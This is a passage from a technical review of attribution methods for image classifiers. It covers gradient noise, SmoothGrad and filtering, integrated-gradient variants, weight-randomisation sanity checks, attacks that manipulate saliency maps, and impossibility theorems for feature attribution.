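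That conclusion goes too far. A corner can be useless for the task and still affect the network's output. If altering a pixel there changes the score slightly, a non-zero derivative is correct. The experiment does show that a bright spot on a map need not mark useful evidence. Kim and colleagues themselves caution that not all noise corresponds to irrelevant features.

Muzellec and colleagues approached the question through prediction. For a small change ε to the image, the gradient predicts

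f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + ε · ∇f(x)

One study removed high frequencies from the gradient and measured how much worse the prediction became. Even after heavy filtering, the error stayed close to that of the full gradient. Replacing the gradient with zeros, shuffled values or random noise produced much larger errors. The study concluded that the high frequencies are uninformative and can be treated as noise.

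How far this conclusion extends depends on the changes they tested. If two neighbouring pixels have gradients of 6 and −4, filtering out the difference between them leaves each with the average, 1.

| Change to the two pixels | Prediction from the full gradient | Prediction from the filtered gradient |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1, +0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| +0.1, −0.1 | 1.0 | 0 |

The filtered gradient predicts perfectly when both pixels change together but is useless when they change in opposite directions. Muzellec and colleagues report using different values of ε but don't say whether or how it varied across the image. The changes can't have been uniform, because shuffling a gradient doesn't alter its total, so a shuffled gradient would have predicted the effect of uniform changes as well as the original did. They may still have been fairly smooth. The test shows that low frequencies carry most of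 the useful information about the changes tested, but finer changes could still have large effects.

Mehrpanah and colleagues take the opposite view. They argue that grain in the gradient reflects the network's reliance on high-frequency information for its predictions, so a method that removes the grain describes a smoother substitute for the model. Their SoftPlus experiment supports part of this view. Changing the activation function and retraining produced a different network with a different amount of grain, so at least some of the grain comes from the function the network computes. The smoother networks were also less accurate, as expected if networks rely on high-frequency information, but some of the difference may be because methods for setting initial weights are better established for ReLU networks.

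"Reliance" is a stronger claim than their theorem supports. The theorem describes how quickly the power of a function's high frequencies falls off, and its proof needs only one sharp transition, however little that transition contributes to the output. The function at the start of the section has rapid variations that dominate its gradient but never change its output by more than 0.01. These variations are part of the function, but it would be misleading to say that the function relies on them.

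The untrained ResNet50's gradient already contained the pattern from the downsampling layers, so that part of the noise can't be evidence of what the network learned in training. It is still a correct description of the computation, because in a max-pooling layer a tiny change to any activation except the largest in its pooling window has no effect on the output.

The two groups can therefore both be right. The high-frequency grain can be a real property of the model and still be a poor guide to the effect of removing an object or darkening a region. However, it may be the most useful part of the gradient for finding tiny pixel changes that fool the classifier.

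Resolving their disagreement over whether the model *relies* on high frequencies would take a different experiment. A researcher could alter photographs along only the high-frequency part of the gradient, then by the same amount along only the low-frequency part, and compare how much the output changes. Repeating this with alterations of different sizes would show at what size, if any, the high-frequency part stops affecting the output.

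## What does it cost to reduce the noise?

SmoothGrad, the best-known remedy for noise, took about 60 times as long as a plain gradient in one benchmark, and its maps scored only slightly better. A simple filter improved the score twice as much and added about a seventh to the running time, but it needs tuning first. Both remedies also make the map differ from the model's actual gradient.

### SmoothGrad as blurring

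With enough noisy copies, SmoothGrad gives the exact gradient of a blurred model, because the average of several derivatives is the derivative of the average. Take the function from the previous section, f(x) = x + 0.01 · sin(1000x), whose slope swings between −9 and 11. Blurring with normal noise of standard deviation σ leaves the straight line alone and multiplies the height of a wave of frequency ω by

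exp(−ω²σ²/2)

With ω = 1000 and σ = 0.003, this factor is about 0.011. The swing in the slope shrinks from 10 to about 0.11, so the blurred function's slope stays between 0.89 and 1.11.

That result requires averaging infinitely many noisy copies. The slope at a single copy typically differs from the average by about 7. Averaging 50 copies divides this error by √50, which leaves about 1.0, as large as the true slope of the line. If a model applies f to every pixel and adds up the results, about one pixel in six still gets a negative score. The errors at neighbouring pixels are unrelated, so they show up as grain. Reducing the error to 0.1 takes 5,000 copies, equivalent to 10,000 forward passes, which is more than RISE needs with 4,000 masks.

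Stronger noise changes what the map describes and doesn't reduce this sampling error. In the worked example, SmoothGrad gives x₂ a score of 1.56 with σ = 0.3 but only 0.84 with σ = 1, because the stronger noise puts more of the copies where unit B is on. Mehrpanah and colleagues describe the method as a band-pass filter. Differentiation amplifies rapid variations, while averaging suppresses them. The product of the two factors peaks at the frequency ω = 1/σ, so σ determines which variations in the model the map emphasises.

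### Averaging LRP maps

LRP maps can be averaged in the same way. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) studies how quickly these averages converge. It also covers averages over recoloured copies of an image, which are common in medical imaging. The error again shrinks only in proportion to one over the square root of the number of copies, but for some LRP rules it has an upper bound that doesn't depend on the model's weights.

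One such rule passes relevance only to positive contributions:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [max(zᵢⱼ, 0) / Σₖ max(zₖⱼ, 0)] · Rⱼ

If the output starts with a relevance of 1, every score lies between 0 and 1, however large the weights are. A gradient has no such limit, and doubling the weights in each of ten layers can multiply it by 1,024.

Binder and colleagues use a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, to turn the range of possible scores into a number of copies:

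m = (range² / 2t²) · ln(2/δ)

Here t is the error the user will accept and δ is the probability of exceeding it. For a range of 1, an error of 0.05 and a probability of 5 per cent, the formula gives 738 copies. If 50,176 pixels share a total score of 1, their average score is about 0.00002, and limiting the error to that size with the same probability would take more than four billion copies. The formula is a poor guide to how many copies a heatmap needs because it assumes the worst case, and real scores usually vary much less between copies.

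The independence from weights may also matter less than it seems, because doubling all the weights scales up a gradient and its sampling error by the same factor, and the heatmap looks the same after rescaling. For LRP rules that also pass on negative contributions, the limit grows exponentially with depth. With one common setting and ten layers, the range is 786,432.

### Time and faithfulness

Muzellec and colleagues timed attribution methods on 100 photographs, using ResNet50 and an Nvidia T4 graphics processor. They then ran the insertion and deletion tests described earlier on 1,280 photographs. Their faithfulness score is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve.

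| Method | Seconds per 100 images | Faithfulness | Seconds with filter | Faithfulness with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.28 |
| Integrated gradients | 42.7 | 0.24 | 41.3 | 0.31 |
| SmoothGrad | 46.6 | 0.23 | 48.3 | 0.37 |
| VarGrad | 41.5 | 0.36 | 40.6 | 0.35 |
| Grad-CAM | 5.24 | 0.31 | – | – |
| Occlusion | 368 | 0.20 | – | – |
| RISE | 626 | 0.41 | – | – |

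Without the filter, SmoothGrad gains 0.05 over the plain gradient. Occlusion gains only 0.02 and takes about 470 times as long as the plain gradient. RISE has the highest score but takes 800 times as long as the plain gradient. Grad-CAM seems to score well for the time it takes, if a coarse map is good enough.

VarGrad also uses noisy copies, but it takes the variance of the gradients instead of their mean. It does much better than SmoothGrad in about the same time, even though the variance doesn't measure how much an input contributes to the output. In a linear model the gradient is the same for every copy, so VarGrad gives every input a score of zero, even one that determines the whole output. For the sine function above, the variance is about 50 everywhere, and all of it comes from the ripple. VarGrad's good performance suggests that the gradient fluctuates most in the parts of a photograph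 that matter for the class, so its scores can help find those parts.

Muzellec and colleagues point out that methods that alter the input may score well because the test alters it too. RISE ranks pixels by how the model responds to partly hidden images, and the test measures the same kind of response, which may well have helped RISE. But their example is occlusion, which barely beats the plain gradient here, so resembling the test isn't enough for a high score.

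The scores also depend on what replaces a deleted pixel. The table uses zero. When Muzellec and colleagues used random noise instead, VarGrad's score fell from 0.36 to 0.16 and that of integrated gradients from 0.24 to 0.06, well below the plain gradient's 0.17. RISE's score fell to 0.34, behind that of HSIC, a method that measures the statistical dependence between random masks and the output. The gap of 0.05 between SmoothGrad and the plain gradient is small compared with these shifts.

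### A low-pass filter

The filter in the table, which Muzellec and colleagues call FORGrad, splits the gradient into waves across the picture, removes those above a cut-off frequency and adds the rest back together. It doesn't run the model again, so filtering 100 plain gradients took about a tenth of a second. For SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, it filters each gradient before they are combined. Someone who has only the finished map can filter that instead, although SmoothGrad then reaches 0.32 rather than 0.37.

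The right cut-off depends on both the network and the attribution method. For each combination, Muzellec and colleagues tried a range of cut-offs on 1,280 images and kept the one with the highest average faithfulness. The results in the table come from different images. They don't report how long the tuning took. If each insertion or deletion curve takes 20 forward passes and the search covers 20 cut-offs, tuning takes about a million passes, about as many as RISE needs for 250 maps. Like FastSHAP's training, tuning is worthwhile only for producing many maps from the same model.

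More seriously, the search maximises the same score that the benchmark reports. The improvement also comes almost entirely from insertion. In the random-noise version of the test, the filter raised the plain gradient's insertion score from 0.27 to 0.37, but its deletion score got slightly worse, from 0.08 to 0.09 (lower is better). Six of the seven methods improved on insertion, while only integrated gradients improved on deletion.

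This pattern may arise because a filtered map reveals a connected piece of the object, which a network may recognise more easily than the same number of scattered pixels. Muzellec and colleagues checked for a bias towards smooth maps by scoring random ones, and found that smooth blobs did no better than scattered points. But a randomly placed blob usually misses the object, so the check can't rule out an advantage for smooth maps centred on the object.

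The benefit also varies between networks. On a vision transformer, the filter raised the plain gradient's score only from 0.09 to 0.10, but raised SmoothGrad's from 0.11 to 0.17, just below RISE's 0.18. On ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, the filter lowered the score of integrated gradients from 0.11 to 0.07.

### The explanation gap

Mehrpanah and colleagues use the "explanation gap" to measure how far a smoothed map departs from the original model. A smoothed map describes a smoother substitute for the model, and the gap is the squared difference between the model's gradient and the substitute's, summed over the data. A plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition.

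For the sine function, the square of the original slope averages 51, the square of the blurred slope averages about 1, and the squared difference between the two slopes averages about 49. This gap is large, but the ripple barely affects the output, so a map with such a gap can still be a good guide to larger changes in the input.

Most methods never construct their substitute model explicitly, so Mehrpanah and colleagues use the change in the map's expected frequency, their measure of graininess, as a proxy. The table shows their results for two small convolutional networks, one with ReLUs and the other with SoftPlus.

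| Method | ReLU network: graininess | Gap | SoftPlus network: graininess | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |

The plain gradient of the SoftPlus network is smoother than SmoothGrad's map of the ReLU network and takes only one backward pass to compute. But it explains a different model, which requires its own training.

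The proxy measures how much a method changes the texture of a map and can't tell us whether the map highlights the right place. Mirroring a map from left to right leaves its expected frequency unchanged, so the gap is zero even though the map now highlights the wrong side of the picture. The small gap for integrated gradients is therefore no evidence that its map is close to the gradient. Mehrpanah and colleagues say that the values are mainly useful for comparing methods.

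On larger pretrained networks, SmoothGrad's gap was only 0.017 for ResNet50 and 0.001 for a vision transformer. The small gap on the transformer means that averaging hardly reduced the grain, from 0.222 to 0.221.

### Other paths and baselines for integrated gradients

Saturation also adds noise to integrated gradients. The class probability often levels off early on the path from black to the full photograph, but the method still includes the gradients from the remaining steps. With a black baseline, black pixels always get a score of zero, even when the black parts of an object identify it, because the formula multiplies each score by the difference between the pixel and the baseline.

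Researchers have tried many other baselines and paths. Blur integrated gradients starts from a blurred copy of the image, and expected gradients averages over baselines drawn from the data. Guided integrated gradients changes the pixels with the smallest derivatives first, to keep the path away from steep regions. Each step depends on the previous one, so the steps can't all run in parallel.

Another approach keeps the path but changes how each step counts. At every step, the method takes the change in output and divides it among the inputs:

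Rᵢ = Σₖ wᵢ(k) · [f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾)]

The weights wᵢ(k) add up to 1 at each step k, so a step where the output stays flat contributes almost nothing. IDGI, an earlier method, makes the weights proportional to the squared gradients. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, use a softmax of the squared gradients instead:

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

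Their method, ERIG, has a temperature τ that controls how easily the weight concentrates on a few inputs. They found that τ = 3 worked well on several networks. With three inputs, the two rules give these weights:

| Gradients at one step | IDGI | ERIG, τ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.1, 0 | 0.90, 0.10, 0 | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 6, 2, 0 | 0.90, 0.10, 0 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 |

When gradients are small, ERIG treats them as uninformative and divides the change almost equally among the inputs. Squaring the gradients also removes their signs, so inputs with gradients of −6 and 6 get the same share, and when the output rises, both appear to have helped raise it.

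Myana and colleagues compared ERIG with five other methods, using 200 steps for the methods that follow a path. ERIG roughly matched the best of the others on insertion and deletion tests, and it outlined the object better, scoring about 28 per cent higher on average than the next-best method. Each ERIG step takes at most about 25 per cent longer than a step of integrated gradients, so a 200-step map takes the equivalent of roughly 500 forward passes, compared with 197 for occlusion with 196 patches.

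The reported gains in stability are much larger, but they depend on the measure. One measure is the greatest distance between the map of an image and the maps of slightly altered copies. By that measure, ERIG was 31 to 200 times as stable as the next-best method on the six networks in the main comparison. However, the distance shrinks with the scores, so a map with smaller scores automatically looks more stable. Dividing the distance by the magnitude of the map reduces ERIG's advantage to between 1.4 and 13 times. It also reverses some comparisons between older methods. Guided integrated gradients looks more stable than integrated gradients on all six networks before the division, but less stable on four of them afterward.

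Even the corrected measure would give an uninformative explanation a good score. As τ grows, the weights become equal and the map becomes flat. A flat map is very stable but doesn't show which pixels mattered. Myana and colleagues recognise this and warn that low noise and high stability don't guarantee faithfulness. In their results, SmoothGrad had lower estimated noise than integrated gradients on all six networks, but it also had lower insertion scores on all six.

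*Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution*, by Henry, Ruget and colleagues, introduces SIGMA, a method that uses no baseline. SIGMA starts from the photograph and alters it until the class probability falls below 1 per cent. At each step it draws a random change to all the pixels, queries the model with that change added and with it subtracted, and moves in the direction that lowers the probability. A random direction barely lines up with the gradient for a photograph, so the path is probably mostly accumulated noise, and the final images do look like noisy versions of the original. In that respect, SIGMA resembles SmoothGrad as much as integrated gradients.

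SIGMA rescales the gradient at each step so that its values add up to the drop in probability. This can inflate the scores when positive and negative gradients nearly cancel. Suppose the probability drops by 0.05. If two pixels have gradients of 3 and 2.9, each scores about 0.025. If the gradients are 3 and −2.9, the scores are 1.5 and −1.45, so this step counts about 60 times as much for the same drop.

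Henry and colleagues average the maps from seven random paths. Each step requires two queries and a gradient, equivalent to about four forward passes, so seven paths of 50 steps would take about 1,400 passes. The standard error falls with the square root of the number of paths, so halving it would take 28 paths. The differences between paths also give an error estimate for every pixel, which a single path can't provide.

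The results are too mixed to make it easy to recommend one path for every task. On a test that reveals pixels in order of importance, SIGMA scored 0.60 and integrated gradients 0.53 on ResNet50, but on a vision transformer SIGMA scored 0.75 and integrated gradients 0.76. On X-ray images of baggage, SIGMA's highest-scoring pixel fell inside the area marked by experts 58 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for integrated gradients. On lung scans, SIGMA's rate was also 58 per cent, but that of integrated gradients was 94 per cent.

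### Training for cleaner gradients

Anyone who trains the model can try to make its gradient smoother in the first place. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, show why this should help with a model that has a single layer, f(x) = H(w · x). When the input changes from x to x′, the change in the gradient is at most

max|H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖

where H″ is the curvature of the activation function. The maximum curvature of SoftPlus is β/4, so the gentle version with β = 0.9 has a maximum of 0.225. A ReLU has a sharp bend, so no finite limit of this kind exists for it. The formula therefore supports the use of SoftPlus, but it doesn't directly cover deep networks with ReLUs.

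Bhusal and colleagues used adversarial training instead of changing the activation function. This method finds a small change to each training image that makes the model's error as large as possible, then trains the model on the altered image. This tends to make the model less sensitive to tiny changes. They also added a block near the start of the network to blur its internal feature maps.

The search greatly increases the computation needed for training. On the two datasets of small images, it took 40 forward and backward passes for every training step, which requires about 28 times as much computation as ordinary training, by the operation counts given earlier. After training, though, a plain gradient takes no more computation than before.

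The greater cost was in accuracy:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, pictures of clothing | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| ImageNette, larger photographs | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |

On ImageNette, the model with blurring made about nine times as many mistakes as the ordinary one. It resisted deliberate attacks better, so some developers may want adversarial training for that reason, but few would accept so many more mistakes just to get cleaner heatmaps.

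The maps improved in some ways. They changed less when Bhusal and colleagues added noise to the image, and on CIFAR-10 the scores were concentrated on fewer pixels. In a test that removes pixels, the faithfulness of the plain gradient rose from 0.13 to 0.19 on ImageNette, but that of integrated gradients fell from 0.32 to 0.28 on Fashion-MNIST. When the change in the map was compared with the change in the model's logits, ordinary training gave the most stable plain gradients on all three datasets. Adversarial training made them less stable, and blurring recovered only part of that loss.

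Bhusal and colleagues also showed plain-gradient maps from the three kinds of model to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, without saying which model each map came from. The students rated how much each map made them trust the model's classification, from 1 to 5. The average rating was 2.02 for ordinary training and 3.14 for adversarial training with blurring. The images came from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the model trained adversarially with blurring was about ten percentage points less accurate than the ordinary one.

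## Do the maps describe what the model computes?

An edge detector marks the places in a photograph where the brightness changes sharply. It uses no neural network or training data, yet its output can look like an attribution map. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared edge detector output with attribution maps for Inception v3, an image classifier, and found that the maps from guided backpropagation were the most similar. So a map that shows a clean outline of a bird is not evidence that the network used the outline to recognise the bird.

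### Randomising the weights

If a map depends on what a network has learned, replacing the learned weights with random values should change the map. Adebayo and colleagues tested this on Inception v3. They randomised the weights in 17 steps, working from the output down to the input, and compared the map after each step with the original. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time, keeping the trained weights in the others. They also tested smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

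The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed as the network was randomised. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, failed because their maps stayed the same however much of the network was random. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) confirmed that part of this result came from a bug in the code, which had kept both methods' maps identical even when early layers were random. In that paper's own tests, guided backpropagation still gave the same map after the last layer was randomised. That is enough to fail the method, because the last layer determines which class the network predicts.

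With integrated gradients and gradient × input, the signs of the scores lost all relation to the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. But the bird remained recognisable in the maps, and the absolute values of the scores still correlated with the original ones.

Both methods multiply by the input, which is enough to produce this effect. Suppose a fifth of the pixels in a picture of a digit are white (value 1) and the rest are black (value 0). Multiplying the picture by two unrelated sets of normally distributed random numbers gives two results with zero correlation. The correlation between their absolute values, however, is about 0.58, because both results are zero at every black pixel. The digit is visible in both, although neither contains any information about a model.

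Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. Maps from the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM changed considerably. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence, even though the network had learned nothing general about digits. The signs changed in maps from integrated gradients and gradient × input, but the digit remained easy to see.

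Even the plain gradient can trace edges without any learning. In a network with a single layer of one 3-by-3 filter, whose outputs pass through ReLUs and are then added up, the gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter's weights and on which nearby ReLUs are on. In a patch of even sky, the ReLUs are either all on or all off, so all pixels get the same score. At an edge, the pattern of active ReLUs changes, and so do the scores.

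### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) worked out what guided backpropagation does in a network with random weights. For each image patch, the backward pass sums the filters that responded to that patch, each multiplied by a weight from the layer above.

Random filters that respond to a patch resemble it on average. If the patch has two pixels with the values (1, 0), a filter responds only when its first number is positive. When the filters' numbers are drawn from a standard normal distribution, the filters that respond average about (0.8, 0), a fainter copy of the patch. In a plain gradient, about half of the weights from the layer above are negative, so the copies cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation drops the negative weights, so the copies add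 up and the image reappears, whichever class the user wants to explain.

This works well only if the filters are small, because the number of filters needed grows with their size. In the experiments, a convolutional network with 64 filters redrew a cat more clearly than a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units, each connected to the whole image.

Trained filters respond to particular patterns, such as edges, so the reconstruction leaves out patches without those patterns. The reconstruction still barely depends on the class. Nie and colleagues used VGG-16 to compare maps for pairs of randomly chosen classes on 10,000 images. The two plain-gradient maps differed from each other far more than the two guided backpropagation maps did. Randomising the fully connected layers at the end of the network also made almost no difference to the guided backpropagation maps.

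In another test, Nie and colleagues altered a picture of a panda so slightly that a person would barely notice, but the network now classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The guided backpropagation map hardly changed, which counts against the method. The plain-gradient map changed greatly, which they took as evidence that it depends on the predicted class. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because small alterations can also greatly change a gradient map without changing the prediction.

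### How later layers lose their influence

Sixt and colleagues found a similar failure in many methods that modify the backward pass, including several versions of LRP. One LRP rule passes relevance only to positive contributions, so the matrix that carries relevance through a layer has no negative entries. As more of these matrices are multiplied together, the columns of the product become more alike.

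Suppose every layer has two units. The first unit passes 70 per cent of its relevance to the first unit below and 30 per cent to the second. The second unit passes 40 per cent to the first unit below and 60 per cent to the second. The table tracks two explanations, one starting with all the relevance at the first output and the other with all of it at the second output.

| Layers passed | Explaining the first output | Explaining the second output |
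|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.700, 0.300 | 0.400, 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.556, 0.444 |
| 5 | 0.572, 0.428 | 0.570, 0.430 |

After five layers, the explanations of two different outputs are practically the same. The product of the matrices has approached a matrix of rank one, in which every column is a multiple of a single vector c. Such a matrix has the form C = cγᵀ, so for any starting relevance v,

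Cv = c(γᵀv)

The bracket is a single number, so the later layers can change only the brightness or overall sign of the map, and software usually rescales the brightness for display. Negative entries can keep the two explanations from converging to a common direction, and would do so if the 0.4 in the example were −0.4.

The proof covers non-negative matrices that approach a limit, with some exceptions. Layers with small convolutional filters converge more slowly because distant parts of the image take longer to mix. But when Sixt and colleagues tested VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on 200 images, most of the modified methods converged far enough to give nearly identical maps for the correct class and a random one. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, LRP with the positive-only rule produced almost the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel".

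RectGrad, which Kim and colleagues proposed to reduce noise in the maps, discards all but the largest values during the backward pass. It failed too. Discarding the smaller values removes noise, but also most of the class's influence on the map.

DeepLIFT was the only modified method to pass. It tracks positive and negative contributions separately but lets them affect each other at every layer. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged like the others. The epsilon rule of LRP also passed, as expected, because it is equivalent to gradient × input in ReLU networks. The result therefore doesn't apply to every method called LRP, and it gives no direct reason to distrust AttnLRP, which doesn't discard negative contributions.

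A common compromise is to use the epsilon rule for the last layers and a rule that favours positive contributions for the rest. On VGG-16, this made the maps respond to randomisation, but mostly by making whole regions brighter or dimmer, while the details within each region stayed the same.

Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed the problem because most test photographs contain a single object. A map that outlines the object looks right for the correct class, and nobody asks for a map for another class. They add that some applications may not need the later layers. In brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, for example, simple local features predict the disease and little in the image is evidence against it.

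### What is wrong with the randomisation test?

Critics soon questioned whether failing the test always means that a method ignores the model. Sundararajan and Taly pointed out in 2018 that integrated gradients passes if the comparison keeps the signs of the scores. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) found that the outcome also depends on the task. They built images with two objects, trained one network to recognise the first object and another to recognise the second, and compared the maps from these networks with those from a random network. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation passed this version of the test.

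*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) makes the most detailed case against using the test to rank methods. Five of its six authors helped invent LRP, and several versions of LRP do badly in the test, but the paper's arguments can be checked independently.

Their first argument is that a method can do well on the test by producing noise. The test usually measures the similarity of two maps with an index called SSIM, which is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. A method that ignored the model and returned fresh random noise each time would therefore get an almost perfect result. Gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which users complain about, and this may explain part of their success in the test.

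Randomisation also leaves much of the model intact. If the early layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no later layer can, whether trained or random, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. If one group of units is ten times as active as another of the same size, and random weights give the stronger group a positive effect on a unit in the next layer, the weaker group contributes more to that unit only about 3 per cent of the time.

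Skip connections preserve even more of the signal. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the end of ResNet-34, the logits stayed closely correlated with the original ones because much of the signal had bypassed that layer. A complete change in the attribution map would therefore have misrepresented how much the model had changed.

They also ran a different test on 1,000 photographs. For each map, they blurred the 30 highest-scoring regions of the photograph one after another and measured how far the class probability fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did clearly better than the plain gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients. This ranking is roughly the reverse of the one from the randomisation test.

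These results are compatible because a map that outlines the only object in a photograph will highlight regions that matter, even if the map would look the same for any other class. The blurring test measures whether the map highlights important regions, not whether it explains why the network chose "cat" over "dog". Sixt and colleagues' comparison of classes avoids most of Binder and colleagues' objections because it leaves the trained network unchanged. Binder and colleagues accept randomisation as a pass-or-fail check and object only to comparing the scores of methods that pass.

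Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image model, HiT, and concludes from the low similarity between maps that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. This conclusion is too strong, since noise would also have produced low similarity. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) defends the modified methods by arguing that their maps show the input information used in a decision rather than a score for each input. If so, the maps may still help find misleading patterns in the data, but a brighter pixel did not necessarily contribute more to the decision. In 2026, Sarpong and Commey still used guided backpropagation as their example of a modified backward rule that fails the test.

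### Nearly identical images with different maps

A map can depend on the model and still be easy to manipulate. *Interpretation of neural networks is fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) showed that small changes to an image can substantially change its map while the predicted class stays the same. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) altered images to produce maps chosen in advance. In one example, an almost imperceptible change to a photograph of a dog made its map match that of a cat in another photograph. In another, the map displayed a sentence stating that the explanation had been manipulated.

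They tried the attack on 100 images with each of six methods: plain gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP and PatternAttribution, which also modifies the backward pass. The predicted class never changed, and the outputs typically moved by about a thousandth. The attack also worked on three other networks.

The shape of the network's output explains this. Images that give the same output form a surface in the space of possible images, just as points of equal height form a contour line on a map. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it turns the gradient but leaves the output unchanged. On a circular contour with a radius of 0.01, for example, a step of 0.016 along the circle turns the gradient by about 90 degrees.

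For a network with SoftPlus in place of ReLU, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that

‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, p₀) ≤ β · C · d(p, p₀)

where h is the gradient scaled to length 1, d is the distance between the images p and p₀ along the surface, and λ is the surface's greatest curvature in that area. C depends on the weights, and β is again the sharpness of SoftPlus. As β grows, the limit disappears. The surfaces of a ReLU network consist of flat pieces that meet at sharp corners, like the one where unit B switches on in the worked example.

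The formula also suggests a defence. Dombrowski and colleagues kept the trained ReLU network for predictions but used SoftPlus with β around 1 to compute the maps. This largely restored the original maps after an attack and made new attacks harder. SmoothGrad gave similar protection, but it needs a gradient for each noisy copy of the input, while the SoftPlus version needs only one. The maps from both methods describe a smoother function than the one that made the prediction.

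The plain gradient is the true slope at both images, so the error comes from treating that slope as the reason for the prediction. If two nearly identical scans get the same diagnosis but different maps, a doctor can't rely on either map to explain the diagnosis.

Methods that only alter the input can also be fooled. In 2020, Slack and colleagues built a biased classifier that could hide its bias from LIME and from SHAP, a family of methods for estimating Shapley values. That attack requires control over the model, whereas Dombrowski and colleagues changed only the image.

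### An impossibility theorem

A more general negative result also applies to slower methods. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider using attribution scores to predict how a model's output responds to a small change in one input. For instance, a loan applicant may want to know whether a higher credit score would help.

The theorem applies to methods with two properties. One is completeness, which also applies when the baseline is a whole dataset: the scores then add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline. The other is linearity. Whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input,

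f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

the score of input j is the score it would receive from fⱼ alone. For such a model, the two properties together leave only one possible score:

Rⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − the average of fⱼ over the baseline

That difference contains no information about the slope of fⱼ at xⱼ. The table shows four one-input models, each with a baseline of 0 and an actual input value of 1.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score | Slope at 1 |
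|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rises to 2 at x = 0.5, then falls | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rises to 1 at x = 0.5, then falls | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

An input can get a positive score even when the output falls as that input rises, and a score of zero even when the output is sensitive to it. Integrated gradients and exact Shapley values both give the scores in the table.

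The theorem needs two further conditions. First, some of the baseline must lie outside the small range of values the user is asking about. A black image usually meets this condition, as does a training set with at least one example outside the range. Second, the set of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near x with many different behaviours elsewhere. Moderate-sized ReLU networks meet this condition, but linear models don't, and their scores do reveal the slope.

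Bilodeau and colleagues define guessing by two success rates, one for models whose output rises and one for models whose output falls. Suppose a user ignores the map and answers "falls" at random 30 per cent of the time. The user will be right for 30 per cent of falling models and 70 per cent of rising ones, and these rates add up to 100 per cent. The researchers prove that no rule based only on complete and linear scores can guarantee a higher total.

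"Guarantee" refers to the worst model in each group, so the scores can still be useful for many models that people train. But to rely on them, a user needs some other reason to believe the model is one of these. Bilodeau and colleagues also report that such methods can fail on average, both for random polynomial models and on eight standard datasets.

The proof does not depend on how a method computes its scores. Shapley sampling takes far more computation than integrated gradients, but both aim at scores that are complete and linear. More computation brings the sampled scores closer to the exact Shapley values, but it does not make those values more useful for answering this question.

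The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. It correctly gives the effect of a very small change to an input but can be inaccurate for larger changes. Occlusion isn't complete either, as the worked example showed, but it measures the effect of replacing an input.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model directly. For the loan applicant, this means recomputing the decision with slightly higher credit scores. A few forward passes are enough for one input, but checking many inputs or combinations takes more. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which the researchers took Shapley values near zero as evidence that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the outcome. The last row of the table shows why this doesn't follow. The researchers could instead have removed each criterion and recalculated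 the outcome.

### Why faithfulness tests disagree

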